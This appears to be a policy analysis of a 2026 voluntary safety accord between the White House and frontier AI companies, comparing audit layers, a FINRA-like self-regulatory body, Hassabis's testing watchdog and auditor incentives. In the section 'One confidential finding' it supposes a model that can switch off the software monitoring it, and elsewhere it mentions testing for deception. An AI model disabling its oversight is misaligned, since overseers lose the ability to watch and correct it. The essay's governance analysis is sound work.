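The accord has two names. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using President Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) gives the accord's title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Reports under both names list the same signatories and terms, and link to the same Truth Social post by Trump.

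Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should implement four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and how well they follow its intentions, during both training and use. It also ensures that they do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
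2. An internal review team. These staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator. An independent outsider assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
4. A board committee. Independent directors receive reports from everyone above and make sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories wrote that they were committed to these measures whether or not a law required them. But nobody announced a way to enforce the commitments, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The text does not specify who would do the outside evaluations, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026). The auditor gives its findings to the board committee, and the reported terms do not require the company to publish them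 or show them to the government.

The accord still adds to earlier promises. Anthropic's own policy requires a full outside review only in narrow circumstances, while the accord has no such condition. Musk's company had not signed the White House commitments of 2023 and does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum. The controls also apply during training, so they should cover models that a company never releases.

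The main weakness is the phrase "as intended", because each company decides what counts as intended. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had chosen to monitor only the activities it considered riskiest, and an auditor might have found that this monitoring was operating as intended.

Four layers also provide less protection than four independent ones would. If each layer independently caught 60% of failures, fewer than 3% would get past all four (0.4^4). But the auditor and review team rely on records from the first layer, and the board committee knows mostly what the others tell it, so if the first layer does not record a failure, the other three may miss it too.

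Signatories have taken some costly safety measures since September. Anthropic, for example, delayed a stage of training in November, but Amodei presented the delay as a step towards the legislation he wanted, not as compliance with the accord. The reported terms set no deadline for hiring an auditor, so outsiders would struggle to say that a company was late.

Supporters disagree about what should come next. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord a start. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks treated it as "mission accomplished" because the companies had accepted responsibility for safety. In a Cato Institute post, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

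### How brokers regulate each other

Under the accord, each company arranges its own audit. By contrast, a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) makes and enforces rules for a whole industry, supervised by a government agency that can overrule it. Most proposals for an AI SRO refer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers.

FINRA is private, but every brokerage firm must belong to it to trade securities, as Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, whose fees provide most of its $1.3 billion budget. It inspects its members, investigates suspected violations and can impose fines, suspensions or permanent bans. A member can appeal to FINRA itself, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that oversees it, and finally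 to a federal court.

The SEC also controls FINRA's rules and requires most of its directors to be independent of the industry. Minor rule changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes need public comment and the SEC's approval first, which often takes a few months but is usually faster than passing a law through Congress.

FINRA's record is mixed. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, thinks its fines are too low and says some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay a multimillion-dollar fine from time to time than to comply. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", but applied the label to none in the first year. The consultancy SLCG identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved it. SLCG advises law firms that work on securities cases,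 so it may favour a stricter regulator, but it used public records that others can check.

### Proposals for an AI standards body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI body along these lines in July 2026. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, sets out a plan with two stages:

1. At first, companies would voluntarily give the body their frontier models up to 30 days before release. It would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception.
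2. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States.

The AI watchdog proposed by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis would use benchmark scores to decide which models count as frontier, so startups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. AI companies would pay most of the costs. The watchdog would update its tests perhaps every three months, and eventually write its own secret ones so companies couldn't train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he wanted most of the board to be independent and hoped the watchdog would be running by the end of the year.

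The plan covers models before release, so a company could use its most dangerous model internally without ever submitting it. "Up to 30 days" is also a maximum, so in the voluntary stage a company could hand over a model two days before launch and still claim to have taken part.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", and even Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation. Kahn, citing Bloomberg, adds that the Trump administration was considering a similar body under the SEC. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body of their own by mid-September. Musk wanted rivals, including three or four Chinese companies, to test each other's models.

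But the company heads disagreed about who should have the final word. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares their proposals. Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block releases from its first day. Altman preferred an American-led international forum, loosely based on the agency that inspects nuclear sites.

In April, Thomas, a Harvard law student, had proposed a stricter design than Hassabis's. Congress would create a supervising agency and require every company above certain thresholds for measures such as computing power or revenue to join an SRO, which would be the Frontier Model Forum. The SRO could set minimum testing periods, require outside audits, fine a company, suspend its model or, in extreme cases, ban the company from operating. The agency would have the final say, partly because the Constitution limits how much government power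 Congress can give a private body. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name Mark, Thomas concedes that many details of how to adapt the SRO model are still unspecified.

### One confidential finding

Suppose testers discover, three weeks before launch, that a company's new model can switch off the software that monitors it. Several rivals use similar software, so their models may be able to do the same. The company wants to keep the finding private because sharing it would reveal how its monitoring works.

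The table follows the finding through each arrangement. Some entries are inferences, because the designers have not settled every detail.

| Arrangement | Who sees the finding | Who can stop the release | How rivals might learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company, its auditor and its board committee | Only the company | The company raises it at one of the signatories' regular meetings |
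| Hassabis's body, voluntary stage | The company, the body and perhaps federal agencies | Only the company | The body adds a test for the fault |
| Hassabis's body, compulsory stage | The same | The body, within the United States | The same |
| Thomas's SRO | The company, the SRO and the supervising agency | The SRO, or the agency by going to court | The SRO adds a test or rule, which rivals' staff may help to write |

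None of these designs clearly requires anyone to warn the rivals, although the nuclear operators' institute regularly shares lessons from near misses with other plants. A new test would probably be the best substitute for a warning. With quarterly updates, the body could check its other members' models for the same fault within about three months, without naming the company where testers first found it. But if the test were secret, a rival might learn only that its model had failed, and would still have to work out why and develop its own fix.

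Thomas's SRO might spread more knowledge, because companies would lend it safety researchers to help write its audit rules. A researcher who had already solved a problem could explain the solution to researchers from other companies. Thomas expects this wouldn't break antitrust law, since Congress would have created the system. But the researcher's employer might prefer to keep the solution private and support a strict rule that its rivals couldn't yet meet. The SRO would also need to stop companies from using its committees to learn about each other's unreleased products.

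In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose three levels of disclosure. The public would see ratings, companies would receive confidential findings, and only people with security clearance would see details of the most dangerous capabilities. This would let a body publish a poor rating without explaining how to disable the monitoring software. Nguyen and colleagues want these levels in place from the first day, because officials tend to classify more and more material when nobody has defined the limits. They also warn that a body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

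### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The companies wrote the accord's principles and will hire the people who check compliance. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, asked what other trillion-dollar industry "marks its own homework", *Human Resources Director* reports. An outside auditor hired by a company is more independent than the company checking itself, but still has a financial reason to be lenient.

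Suppose an auditor earns $4 million a year from an AI company and expects to keep the contract for five years, for a total of $20 million. If the auditor reports a serious failure, there is a 30% chance that the company will replace it, so reporting has an expected cost of $6 million. If the auditor stays silent, there is a 5% chance that the failure will come to light and cost the auditor $60 million in other business, so silence has an expected cost of only $3 million.

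One remedy is to have someone other than the audited company choose the auditor and guarantee the contract, so that the auditor doesn't lose money by reporting problems. Another is to make it riskier for the auditor to stay silent. If a regulator rechecked some audits and raised the chance of discovery from 5% to 15%, staying silent would cost the auditor $9 million on average, more than reporting the problems would. That chance is likely to remain low when audit findings stay private.

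Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, since the companies whose bonds they rated paid them. Nguyen and colleagues propose separating three jobs to avoid repeating this. The people who define "safe" would receive no funding from the AI industry. AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and independent institutions, such as the research organisation RAND, would do the testing.

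Those institutions would still need funding, and large-scale testing is expensive. Nguyen and colleagues would accept money from AI companies if each agreement covered several years and guaranteed access to models, including internal ones. A company then couldn't punish an unwelcome result by withdrawing funding or access. At present, companies grant access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements.

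Auditors also need to agree on what an audit involves. NTIA, an agency in the US Commerce Department, has recommended that the government help develop basic guidelines and certify auditors. Certification could exclude incompetent auditors, but a qualified auditor who depends on one large client would still have a reason to please it.

### Whether the largest companies would control it

FINRA has so many members that few can dominate it. Thomas expects an AI version to have perhaps a dozen members, each with great political influence. Every company would have a seat on the board, so if there were twelve companies and independent directors had to outnumber them, as at FINRA, the board would need at least 13 independents.

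Even a majority of independent directors may not keep a board focused on public priorities. Nguyen and colleagues describe "composition drift", in which changing conflicts of interest among the public's representatives gradually turn the board away from those priorities. This is more likely in AI because so many of the experts work for the companies, used to, or hope to.

Thomas argues that a small membership also has advantages. An agency could supervise a dozen companies much more closely than the SEC can supervise thousands of brokers. Large members would also gain little from using expensive rules to keep out competitors, since developing a frontier model already costs billions of dollars. This answers the worry about costs well, but a large company could still push for a test that favors its own safety methods over its rivals'.

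The largest companies have more power over a voluntary body than over one they must join to sell their models, because they can leave. Suppose a voluntary body costs $300 million a year and charges its members in proportion to their revenue. If two companies earn 60% of the members' revenue, they pay $180 million between them. When one of them objects to a test, the staff know that it could leave and take a large part of their budget with it.

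Members have also abused self-regulation in finance. In the 1990s, Nasdaq dealers avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. The SEC responded by requiring more varied boards, with some seats for the public. Thomas sees this as favouring the model, because an AI body could adopt these reforms from the start.

A government agency can also lose its independence. Kahn reports that Chris Fall, the head of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, resigned in July 2026 after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. A body with its own income might keep its staff longer and would not have to follow government pay limits.

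### Companies that refuse to join

Only six companies signed the accord, which leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer. Kahn reports that in July 2026 a model from the Chinese company Moonshot nearly matched the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. An attacker could therefore use a powerful model whose developer has not promised any of the four layers.

In its compulsory stage, the body Hassabis proposed would also cover foreign developers that wanted American customers. Other countries might rely on its decisions, as many already rely on American drug regulators. But the body would not cover a model that a foreign government built for its own army, because nobody would need permission to sell that model.

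A government can also encourage companies to join. A California bill, SB 813, would give AI companies some protection from lawsuits if a licensed independent organisation verified them. This might attract a careful company with a lot to lose in court, but a reckless one has less reason to join. Thomas points out that even a large company may discount the cost of a catastrophe that would bankrupt it.

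Fear of government action could also make a voluntary system work for a time. After the government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June, OpenAI restricted the launch of GPT-5.6, hoping to avoid the same treatment, according to Axios. Companies might submit models to a standards body for the same reason. The pressure would weaken if companies stopped believing the government would act.

A voluntary body would have particular trouble coordinating a slowdown, which Hassabis wants it to be able to do. If rival companies agreed through the body to delay their models, customers could sue them under antitrust law, as subscribers did in September after the companies only called for a slowdown. The SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to supervise SROs, but Congress gave it that authority for financial markets, so requiring AI companies to join a body under the SEC would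 probably take a new law.

Hassabis's two stages are partly a way around this problem, since testing could begin before Congress acted, and they would give the testers time to find out which tests work. But Hassabis sets no date for the compulsory stage, which would begin only when the tests had proved "effective and robust". Nguyen and colleagues warn that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, so a company that disliked the tests could say for years that they weren't ready. Kahn quotes Yoshua Bengio as saying he understood the practical case for starting with volunteers but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. A law could set the date in advance and give the body until then to improve its tests.
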